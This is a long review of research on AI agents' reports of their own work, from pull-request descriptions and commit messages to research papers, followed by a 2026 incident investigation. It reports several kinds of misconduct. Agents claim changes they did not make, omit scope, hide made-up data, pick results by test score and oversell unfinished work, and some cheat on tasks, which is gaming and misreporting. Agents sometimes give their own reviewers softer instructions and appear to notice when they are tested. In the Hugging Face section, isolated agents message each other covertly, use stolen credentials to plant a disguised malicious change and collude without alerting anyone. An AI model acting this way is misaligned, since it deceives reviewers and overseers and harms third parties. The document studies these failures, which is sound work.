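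Two of the researchers checked the score by hand on 600 pull requests. They labelled each description as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.892). The score flagged 23 of the 42 descriptions they labelled misaligned (a recall of 0.548). It also flagged 8 descriptions that were not misaligned, so 23 of its 31 flags were correct (a precision of 0.742). These figures may slightly overstate the score's accuracy, because the researchers chose the 0.61 threshold using labelled data from the same exercise.

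The 1.7% is therefore the share of descriptions that one rough filter flagged, not an estimate of how many mislead. In the sample, 19 of the 569 descriptions the filter passed were misaligned, or 3.3%. If the same share of the 22,841 it passed in the full collection were misaligned, there would be about 760 more cases, and the true rate would be around 4.6%. This calculation is rough because the sample was stratified by agent, task and score, so it doesn't mirror the full collection, and because 19 cases is a small number to extrapolate from.

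The researchers counted partially aligned descriptions as aligned when they calculated these rates, so even a perfect count of misaligned descriptions would leave out many misleading ones. A description with nine true statements and one false one could easily be classed as partially aligned. This may be the main reason 1.7% is so far below the 37% of coding-agent work reports in which Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim, though those reports also made claims that can't be checked against a diff.

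Gong and colleagues also tried an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are in meaning. It flagged 60% of the pull requests. It caught 79% of the misaligned descriptions in the hand-labelled sample, but only 8.3% of the descriptions it flagged were misaligned. Since 7% of the whole sample was misaligned, descriptions flagged at random would have been misaligned almost as often.

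### What the descriptions got wrong

The researchers then classified 432 partially aligned or misaligned descriptions by hand. GPT-5.2 drafted a list of eight categories and two people refined it. The three largest were:

- *phantom changes*, where the description claims changes that the agent didn't make (45.4%)
- *understated scope*, where it leaves out significant changes (22.0%)
- *placeholder text*, where it is generic or unfinished (18.8%)

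These are shares of the 432 inconsistent descriptions, not of all pull requests. Most of the 432 were included because the score flagged them, so the shares partly reflect which inconsistencies the score detects best. The true share of understated scope may well be higher than 22.0%, since a description can leave out a lot without being flagged.

Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's cases, while understated scope was the most common fault for Cursor (52.8%) and Devin (41.0%). Some of the phantom changes were probably unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that agents sometimes described a plan and never delivered the code. Almost anyone who opened an empty diff would notice the problem, but a model that read only the description, or a manager counting completed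 tasks, could miss it.

Understated scope is arguably the more dangerous fault for a research team. If an agent changes both the training code and the evaluation script but describes only the first change, the reviewer may attribute a higher score to the training method. The fault was especially common in refactoring, which is meant to reorganize code without changing what it does. Among inconsistent descriptions of refactoring, 40.5% understated the scope.

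### Acceptance and merge times

Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of the gap, because it produced 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests and maintainers accepted only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are 62.2% for flagged pull requests and 82.5% for the others. Most of the remaining difference comes from Codex, and the differences for Cursor, Devin and Claude Code weren't statistically significant.

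The association remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But the data are observational, and an agent that loses track of its task may write both a bad description and bad code. Maintainers could have rejected those pull requests because of the code alone.

Merge times are weaker evidence because a few very slow cases inflate the gap between flagged and unflagged pull requests. Flagged pull requests that maintainers accepted took 55.8 hours on average to merge, against 16.0 hours for the others. The study's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115 flagged merges, and those 112 average only about 34 hours. The other three would have to average about five weeks to produce the overall figure. The same breakdown gives about 13 hours for unflagged pull requests, so a smaller gap remains.

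The researchers describe the difference in time to merge as around 40 hours wasted per pull request. That seems wrong, because time to merge includes nights, weekends and waiting in a queue. Flagged pull requests also received fewer reviews on average (0.42 against 0.74) and fewer comments (0.37 against 0.64).

A pull request can be merged without anyone comparing its description with the code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger part of the same collection and found that the median Codex pull request was merged or closed 0.02 hours (a little over a minute) after it opened. Only 7,408 of 33,596 pull requests, or 22%, received a reviewer's comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests got no review and automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the others.

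Codex was also the only agent that frequently used headings and lists, and Watanabe and colleagues found that well-structured descriptions were associated with faster responses. They acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the faster responses. If a tidy layout does speed up approval, it would also speed up approval of pull requests with false descriptions.

### Agents compared with people

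Two other studies of AIDev compared agents' descriptions with human ones, and they seem to disagree about pull requests. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents described single commits better than people did, but people described whole pull requests slightly better. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found that agents described whole pull requests slightly better. The table gives medians for the first study and means for the second, and 1 would be a perfect match.

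| Study | Texts compared | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and Ghaleb | Commit message and a message that a model generated from the diff | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Pham and Ghaleb | Pull-request description and its commit messages | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | Pull-request description and diff, using the model CodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ogenrwot and Businge | The same, using the related model GraphCodeBERT | 0.83 | 0.78 |
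| Ogenrwot and Businge | The same, using shared words | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they compared different things. Only Ogenrwot and Businge compared pull-request descriptions with the code. Pham and Ghaleb compared the descriptions with commit messages, so an agent that made the same false claim in both places would have scored well.

Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents struggle to combine several commits into one coherent account. That is doubtful, because the median agent pull request in their data contained one commit, compared with two for people, so there was often nothing to combine. A detailed description may also score lower simply because it contains more than a short commit message does.

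Their result for single commits is somewhat stronger, because GPT-4o also rated the agents' commit messages higher than people's. But the median ratings were only 4 out of 10 for agents and 2 for people. A language model may also give higher ratings to text written by other models.

Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, so their data excludes any mismatch that led a maintainer to reject the work. The CodeBERT scores also varied very little. The lowest for any of the 24,014 agent pull requests was 0.72, and half were between 0.91 and 0.96. A useful baseline would be the score of a description paired with someone else's diff. If that were also about 0.9, a score of 0.94 would be almost no evidence that a description is accurate.

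Both studies are decent evidence that descriptions written by agents are usually on topic and that those written by people are not much better, but they don't show how often either kind is true.

### Why a false description can look similar

A false claim often uses nearly the same words as a true one. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) gives an example from Nomad, a program for scheduling work across computers. A model described a change as a fix "for protocol version 3", but the code added support for versions below 3. The message names the right program, feature and number, so almost any measure of similarity would rate it close to the true description. Yet a user on version 2 would wrongly conclude that the fix didn't apply to her.

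Liu and colleagues manually checked 804 commit messages written by three models, each describing the same 268 changes. Between 14.2% and 21.6% of the messages contained a hallucination, depending on the model. These were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, trained specifically for the task, so the rates are outdated and are weak evidence of how often current agents hallucinate.

The researchers tested how well each of 26 automatic measures, including similarity to the code and the model's own confidence, separated sound messages from hallucinated ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best single measure for commit messages reached 0.617. Combining several measures raised this to 0.753.

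The two human annotators also needed practice. Their agreement on commit messages was low in the first two trial rounds (kappa of 0.30, then 0.38), although both could see the diff. It rose to 0.96 after they discussed their differences.

### Asking a model to compare the message with the diff

A language model that reads both texts can do better than a similarity score. Zhang and colleagues tested this with commits from Apache's open-source projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite sound commit messages to introduce one of seven kinds of error, and after filtering they had 52,127 sound and faulty messages. Six open models then judged whether each message matched its diff. The table shows the share of faulty messages that three of the stronger models caught.

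| Error in the message | Kimi K2 | gpt-oss-20B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a change that didn't happen | 94% | 96% | 84% |
| Names the wrong component | 92% | 88% | 77% |
| Names the wrong file | 91% | 90% | 79% |
| Leaves out a significant change | 85% | 81% | 73% |
| States the wrong operation, such as "add" for "remove" | 82% | 75% | 74% |
| Names the wrong function | 82% | 83% | 66% |
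| States the wrong purpose | 67% | 52% | 50% |

According to the paper's abstract, the six models caught an average of 86% of inconsistent commits. But the paper's rates by type match its overall results only if two columns are swapped. With the columns swapped, the models caught an average of about 64% of inconsistent commits and correctly accepted about 86% of consistent ones.

A commit message that gives the wrong purpose for a change is the hardest kind of error to catch because the diff may contain no evidence of the purpose. One altered message claimed that removing a debugging line would improve monitoring. The diff did remove the line, but the real reason was that the line could trigger a bug. gpt-oss-20B accepted the message under every prompt the researchers tried. Telling Kimi K2 to reason step by step raised the share of wrong purposes it caught from 67% to 82%, but also raised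 the share of sound messages it rejected from 17% to 22%.

Omissions were again harder for these three models to catch than additions, though the gap was much smaller than in the medical-notes experiment described earlier. Commits are probably an easier test, because the messages averaged 85 characters and the diffs 36 lines, so a missing change is easier to notice. These results don't show how well the models would do on an agent's pull request, which can run to thousands of lines.

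### Changelogs and release notes

There is much less evidence on changelogs. *SmartNote* (2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4o to write release notes, the summaries that users get with a new version, and to adapt them to different readers. It reports that existing notes often omit details critical to some users and overwhelm others with irrelevant ones. This finding concerns usefulness and doesn't show what share of statements in AI-written notes are false.

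Many older tools build changelogs from commit messages without a language model. They sort entries by a label that must begin each message, such as "feat" for a new feature or "fix" for a repair. *SmartNote* reports that Conventional Changelog, a popular tool of this kind, failed on more than half of the projects examined. If an agent labels a change as a small fix when it breaks existing uses of the code, the changelog will repeat the mistake.

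Ogenrwot and Businge suggest that agents' descriptions match the code closely enough to be used for changelogs and release notes. Their similarity scores can't support that conclusion, because an entry reading "version 3" instead of "below version 3" would score just as well. A changelog built from the descriptions would also repeat their omissions.

A model that writes a changelog from all the commit messages since the last release could announce a function that a later commit removed. Pham and Ghaleb found that later commits removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents added, compared with 4.1% for people, and that half of those removals came within three days. Comparing the code in the last release with the code in the new one would prevent this error.

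### Newer agents

The agent pull requests in AIDev date from December 2024 to July 2025. Copilot and Devin have changed many times since then, so their figures of 8.7% and 0.4% are a poor basis for choosing an agent now.

More recent evidence suggests that false claims have become harder to spot from the list of changed files. Yang and colleagues found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims they collected from coding agents' work reports overstated success. Another 13.3% misreported actions, quantities or the results of checks. In one case, an agent listed a button among "7 locations updated" with a new tooltip, a small box of explanatory text. The agent had built the tooltip and imported it into the button's file, but never made the button display it. Checking only whether the file had changed would not have exposed the false claim.

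*VeeReview* (2026) examines whether agents' pull requests contain evidence that someone verified the work. An automated classifier looked for a test or other check matching each part of a change. In 71.6% of cases where a pull request stated a requirement, the classifier found code but no evidence that the result met it. The corresponding figure for unit tests, which check small pieces of code, was 37.2%. Human reviewers agreed only weakly on the requirement judgments, so the 71.6% figure is very uncertain.

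The tool made its own mistakes when it explained its verdicts. It stated 77 times that a pull request had added no test, and 21 of those statements conflicted with the diff. A reviewer could have caught each error by looking for test files in the list of changes.

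## Research agents' reports on their own work

A reviewer can compare a pull-request description with one diff, but the evidence behind a research result is spread over scripts, logs and data files, and most readers see only the paper or final report. If an agent does poor research but reports it honestly, for example by stating that it ran an experiment with only one random seed, a careful reader can spot the problem. A misleading report that leaves this out may give her no reason to look.

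### Undisclosed data and selected results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that turn a research task into a finished paper. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, invented a puzzle so that no model could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

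To check whether the systems trained on test data, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had trained on the test data. Each system did the project 20 times.

Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported a test accuracy of 100% in three runs and 97.5% in a fourth. In these runs and one other, it had used only part of the data or made up a dataset, although its instructions included code for loading the full dataset. Some of the resulting papers didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory also used partial or made-up data in two runs, and neither paper mentioned it.

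Making a small dataset for a quick trial is normal, and Agent Laboratory logged faster prototyping as its reason for doing so. It becomes a serious problem when the report omits it, because readers will assume that the score came from the benchmark in the task and may have no way to tell that it didn't. Agent Laboratory's accuracy on its made-up data was 66%, a plausible result for the real benchmark.

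Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which of several experiments to develop or report. Good practice is to choose using validation data and to use the test set only once, at the end. They showed each system's selection step five finished candidates, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and vice versa. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results before the reversal, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

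Choosing which method to report by its test score can inflate a result even if every number in the paper is accurate. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 500 questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of about 2 points, so the best of the five would average about 72.4% if their errors were independent. A paper that reported only the best score would overstate that method's accuracy by about 2.4 points on average. The experiment doesn't measure how much the results in the systems' real papers are inflated, though, and the reversed scores are an artificial case.

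Some other choices looked more arbitrary than dishonest. When the task description listed two equally valid metrics with the shape-based one first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which the other would have given better-looking results. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the setup, and used alternatives such as training loss. When choosing from 20 benchmarks, Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list 82% of the time. A reader who saw only the four names might well assume they were chosen for a reason.

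### Auditing with and without the logs

The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for flaws in projects by the two systems. For each type of flaw they gathered 200 projects, half with the flaw and half without, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
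| Training on test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Part of the improvement comes from the study's design. Training on test data and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' real work, so the researchers inserted them by hand. To insert training on test data, they describe changing the code and logs. If they left the system's paper unchanged, no auditor could have found that flaw by reading it. The other two rows are probably a fairer test, and there access to the logs and code raised accuracy by about 15 points.

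Even with full access, an auditor caught only 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 papers had a flaw, it would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 27 of the others. The systems and the auditor date from 2025, so current models may do better.

### Results that agents ignore

An agent can also collect good evidence and then disregard it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this in the step-by-step records, or traces, of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. The tasks came from eight scientific areas, including identifying molecules and running simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step in a set of traces, for example as a hypothesis, test or piece of evidence, and linked the steps that drew on one another.

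In 68% of the traces, the agent collected at least one result that it never used. In 53%, it stated at least one hypothesis that it never tested. An untested hypothesis can still have evidence behind it, so the 53% isn't a rate of unsupported claims. The agent revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the traces.

The exact rates are uncertain, because an appendix table lists unused evidence in 81% of traces for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77% for GPT-4o, while the appendix text gives 88% for both. Many of the unused results may also have been harmless, since a single file listing that the agent didn't need could be enough for a trace to count as having unused evidence. The rate was highest, at 82%, on tasks with a well-defined procedure, where the agents performed best, and it was 60% on tasks that required them to form and test hypotheses.

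In one clearly harmful case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and simulated the spectrum of its leading candidate. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three, and the agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can be wrong. Keeping the hypothesis was a research error. There was also a reporting problem, because the submitted answer was just a chemical structure, and someone who read only that would never learn that the simulation conflicted with the measurement.

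Agents sometimes report conflicts between their evidence and their answers. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data behind the correct answers to a small set of questions. The agents often reported that the remaining data didn't support an answer, then gave the original answer anyway. The Claude agents still received 77% of the credit on the benchmarks. When the researchers reversed the evidence instead, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. An automatic scorer would miss the agents' warnings, and a digest that copied only the answers would omit them.

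### Two papers that their reviewers rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate research failures from reporting failures more clearly than most studies do, because they examined both the finished papers and the records behind them. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to GPUs. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving a different kind of data from what it should expect. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions as conference submissions.

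They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented GPUs and running hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, abandoned those ideas within hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents' failures were mostly failures of research. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and the committed code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. In five cases, a subagent, a helper doing part of the work for the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to double-check its helpers' work and caught all five before the final draft. The count excludes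 any false results that both the main agent and the researchers missed.

Honest papers could still mislead or confuse. In the tabular-data paper, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". The same kind of overgeneralization appears in summaries of published papers, but here the agent had done the experiments itself.

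The personas paper had nearly the opposite fault. Its reviewer called it "dense and heavily hedged" and often couldn't tell what the agent had done or found. The agents had sent their drafts to AI reviewers many times, and when a reviewer criticized the basic design, they tended to narrow the claim and add another caveat. By the end, one AI reviewer complained of a 40-line block of arguments against hypothetical critics.

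The agents also gave too much weight to favourable reviews. The most lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited this as important context in their final reports, although the other reviews were much more negative.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But in a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol had similar research failures, and it too reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one.

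### Overselling on hard tasks

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a much worse experience with slightly older models, which he described in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He found that on large tasks that are hard to check, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, skipped the difficult parts and reported that they had finished.

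In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on other things while it waits. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility, which was accurate but made an unfinished job sound like a design decision. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

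Sometimes the reports did mention a failure, but where he could easily miss it. A limitations section might list something the agent hadn't done without making clear that the task required it. In another project, he had several agents look for ways to raise a score, then asked a model to merge and describe their approaches. One approach got its high score by blatantly cheating. A close reader could have worked this out from the description, but it didn't flag the problem, and he wasted time on the merged version. The model identified the cheating as soon as he asked about it.

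Other AI models were often misled too. A separate reviewer helped, especially when told to distrust existing write-ups and look for a particular kind of cheating. But some write-ups still convinced reviewers that an agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers' instructions named the exact trick. Greenblatt also found that when agents launched their own reviewers, they sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. These failures are an example of the shared errors discussed earlier.

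### An explanation from training

Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model usually has to succeed to score well on a task that a program can check. But when a task is hard to check, a convincing account of a failed attempt may score as well as a success, and it takes less work.

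A grader that penalises admitted failures could discourage honest reporting, even if it penalises hidden ones more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it deducts 2 points for a failure the report admits and 5 points for a hidden failure it discovers. If the chance of discovery is below 40%, leaving a failure out loses fewer points on average than admitting it. Training would then favour reports that admit fewer failures, whether or not the model planned to deceive.

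This fits several of his observations. The agents tended to skip the parts where a failure would be most visible, and seemed to avoid running tests of the whole program that might expose a fault. He thinks this behaviour comes from a jumble of learned habits, and doesn't believe the models have coherent hidden goals or are deliberately sabotaging the work.

He has no direct evidence about the training, however, and some of the failures may be limits of ability, since an agent can't report a flaw it doesn't notice. The correct answers to his direct questions suggest that the information was often available. But a pointed question also prompts an agent to look again, so the answers don't prove that it had noticed the problem when it wrote the report.

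### How far the account generalizes

Greenblatt is one heavy user, and he says his habits make these problems more common. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of what they can do. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary software to see far fewer problems. He has also heard that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at loosely specified tasks.

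Differences between his setting and theirs could explain some of the disagreement. Kirgis and colleagues used a newer model and told the main agent to verify its helpers' results. The agents were also informed that their work would be judged against a conference's standards. The finding of no hidden experiments also depends partly on definitions. Some of the team's collaborators thought settling early for a negative result was itself close to gaming the task.

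In a public discussion of Greenblatt's post, an employee of an AI company accepted his particular observations but said the post gave too little credit for worse things that hadn't happened. The employee, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned", said they don't scheme against their developers or strategically cover up mistakes, and that they generally admit a mistake when asked. Greenblatt agreed that models generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less certain that they don't strategically cover them up. Another commenter broadly agreed with the employee and argued that research on scheming should focus on detecting it, since there was little to fix yet.

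That is mostly a disagreement about how dangerous the models are. Someone deciding whether to build on an experiment has the same problem whether an agent left out a crashed run strategically or out of habit. It is more useful to her that both sides agree agents usually admit a failure when asked. If they do, "Did you complete everything in the instructions?" is an easy question to ask after every report. It won't help if the agent is itself mistaken or has relied on another agent's misleading write-up.

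Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these specific problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone by then. Those estimates apply to tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on work so hard to judge that human experts often disagree about it.

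### Whether newer models report more honestly

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's spring 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports dramatic reductions in important omissions and misleading claims about the model's own actions, according to a summary titled *Section 4a*. For Claude Opus 4.8, the company reported an overall decline in behaviour such as misleadingly claiming success. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model has no new concerning alignment properties. That statement is about risk more than accuracy, and a model could fit that description and still oversell an experiment.

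Anthropic's results are reasonable evidence that its models have improved on the behaviour it tests. Whether the improvement carries over to difficult research is less clear, for three reasons.

The hardest tasks change as models improve. An agent that once oversold its work on four-hour tasks may now report on it accurately but oversell its work on four-day tasks. A fixed set of tests would show only the improvement. Greenblatt raised this objection to the Mythos Preview card and pointed out that the model still cheated on impossible tasks about 20% of the time despite clear instructions not to, much like earlier models.

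A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.8 remarked on being tested more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview did, though one set of measurements, which Anthropic thought were wrong, showed the opposite. Anthropic also found occasional signs that Mythos Preview was considering how a grader would score its work, and even trying to obscure something, without writing this in its visible reasoning. That fits Greenblatt's explanation, and it means that readers may not be able to tell from a model's notes why it left something out.

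A company that trains its models to do well on its own honesty tests may raise their scores more than it improves their honesty. Outside tests can help check for this, and their results so far are mixed. The Opus 4.8 agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues seem to have reported their experiments honestly. But Opus 5.5, a newer model, often overstated its conclusions when Singha Roy and colleagues had it write reports from published sources, though that is a different task from reporting its own experiments. A better comparison would give successive models new research projects that are about equally hard for each model, and have outsiders check each final report against the logs.

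## An investigation that relied on AI analysts: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and it seems they were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked.

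Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. They could read only a small part of the record, so AI agents did most of the reading. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the method in detail, including where it failed. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved, and an internal OpenAI research model made up nearly all the rest.

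### The material and the time available

The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. OpenAI also gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all once.

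The investigators had six days, spread over three visits. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them run up to 400 million tokens a minute through its models, enough in principle to process 1,300 transcripts of that length in under four minutes. OpenAI gave them the roughly $400,000 of computing credits that the analysis used, but METR took no payment for the work. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. Reading those at two minutes a page would take more than 33 hours, and checking them against the transcripts would take far longer.

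### How the analysts worked

Much of the work began with a sweep, in which Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve sweeps on the full set. Sol read each transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI analyst then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked up parts of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy examples. The investigators worked largely from these documents.

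This is layered summarization, but unlike the models in the chain experiments, the second analyst could open the original transcripts. It could therefore have corrected a mistake if it had a reason to check them.

The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, along with parts of many transcripts. The AI analysts had picked out most of those parts, OpenAI's researchers suggested some, and others were random. Checking was hard because a message often made little sense without a lot of context. For instance, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a joint project until they learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

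The investigators say they didn't have time to read much of the final AI-written results on joint projects, team structures or how agents evaded automated security checks.

### Mistakes the investigators found

The AI analysts made several errors that nobody noticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, which had open-ended instructions to look for interesting behaviour, found some good examples of conflict between agents, but many of its claims didn't hold up. The first AI search for deception also missed that the agents in the incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

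One test roughly shows how much an AI search could miss. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts. To estimate how much of the activity these covered, they drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst found the writers of three. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found the writers of six. The first search had therefore missed at least half of the matches in the transcripts, although the numbers are very small.

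The test was still useful, because either result meant that most of the activity was missing from the 285 transcripts. OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. The investigators repeated the test, telling the analyst to search exhaustively, and it traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them.

Tracing a message suits an AI analyst because a person can quickly check the answer by opening the transcript at that point. A person can also check an estimate of when an action happened, but can't look up an agent's motive in the same way. Most actions in the transcripts had no time attached, so the analysts helped build a program to estimate when each one happened. OpenAI looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes.

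The written analysis also had problems that don't show up in a count of errors. It was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings, a salience error. Better prompts helped somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes and written more useful reports.

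### A deception that two analysts played down

During the attack, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository. It labelled the change as routine diagnostics, apparently to avoid attention. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode didn't make clear that the agent's actions were malicious and deceptive, and the investigators call its account substantially misleading.

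They had another AI analyst review the case, and its answer was even less accurate. It wrote that the first account might have *overstated* how concerning the behaviour was, because the agent had approval from the board and might have believed it had the repository owner's approval too. But "the board" was the message board, so the approval came from other agents, most of which were taking part in the same attack. Someone who read only the summary could easily have mistaken "the board" for a more legitimate authority.

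Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They did not see either analyst straightforwardly lie, and they have no specific evidence that either one understated the deception on purpose. A transcript contains the agent's own justifications, and an analyst can repeat those accurately. A checker that compared each claim with the source record might well accept "the agent had approval from the board", because the transcript supports it. The claim is still misleading, because it relies on the agent's view of who was entitled to give approval.

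A more charitable reading can also be correct. In another case, an agent reasoned that one option would look "less suspicious". An analyst argued, plausibly, that the agent was thinking of an automated filter and wasn't trying to fool a person. The investigators kept the case on their list of possible deceptions and put the analyst's objection in a footnote, so readers can judge.

### The case against using Sol

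The most obvious objection to the method is that Sol was analysing an attack in which other copies of Sol had taken part. Those copies had cooperated with other agents on work they knew was out of bounds, and Sol might also cooperate with them as an analyst. The investigators accept this. They noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but aren't confident they would have spotted any, and they suggest that reading so many transcripts about collusion could have made Sol more likely to collude.

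Sol's analysis helped establish that hundreds of agents joined the attack, that they often recognised it was outside their task, and that none of them alerted a person. This is decent evidence against a wholesale cover-up to protect the other agents, but much weaker evidence against a selective one, since an analyst could report all of these findings and still leave out the single worst transcript.

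Ordinary bias seems a more likely problem than a cover-up, and it isn't clear that the bias came from using a related model. Any model that reads a long first-person account might become biased toward the narrator. To find out, the investigators could have given the same transcripts to a model from another company and compared the write-ups. The report doesn't say whether OpenAI would have allowed that. Repeating every sweep would have been expensive, but rechecking a few dozen disputed episodes would have cost far less. It might not have helped much, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

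Wijk and colleagues say that AI helped them understand the incident dramatically faster, and that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time without it. That seems right, because even 20 extra researchers working ten-hour days for all six days would have read only 24 of the 1,300 transcripts, at 50 hours each. The investigators nevertheless say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

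However, reading more randomly chosen passages would have helped. If people read 300 of them and found no cases of a behaviour, they could be about 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than 1% of passages. That estimate wouldn't depend on what Sol flagged as important. They could still easily miss something that happened only once or twice.

### Which conclusions people could check

How far a conclusion depends on the AI analysts varies a great deal.

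| Conclusion | Main evidence | What people read |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents knew the attack was outside their task | Agents' own reasoning | The passages the report quotes or paraphrases |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | AI sweep of all transcripts | Selected passages |
| Most agents joined to learn about the scorer | AI labels for 100 agents | Examples, but no detailed check of the labels |
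| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | AI sweeps of all transcripts | The clearest examples the analysts found |
| No agent alerted a person | AI sweep of all transcripts | A handful of possible cases |

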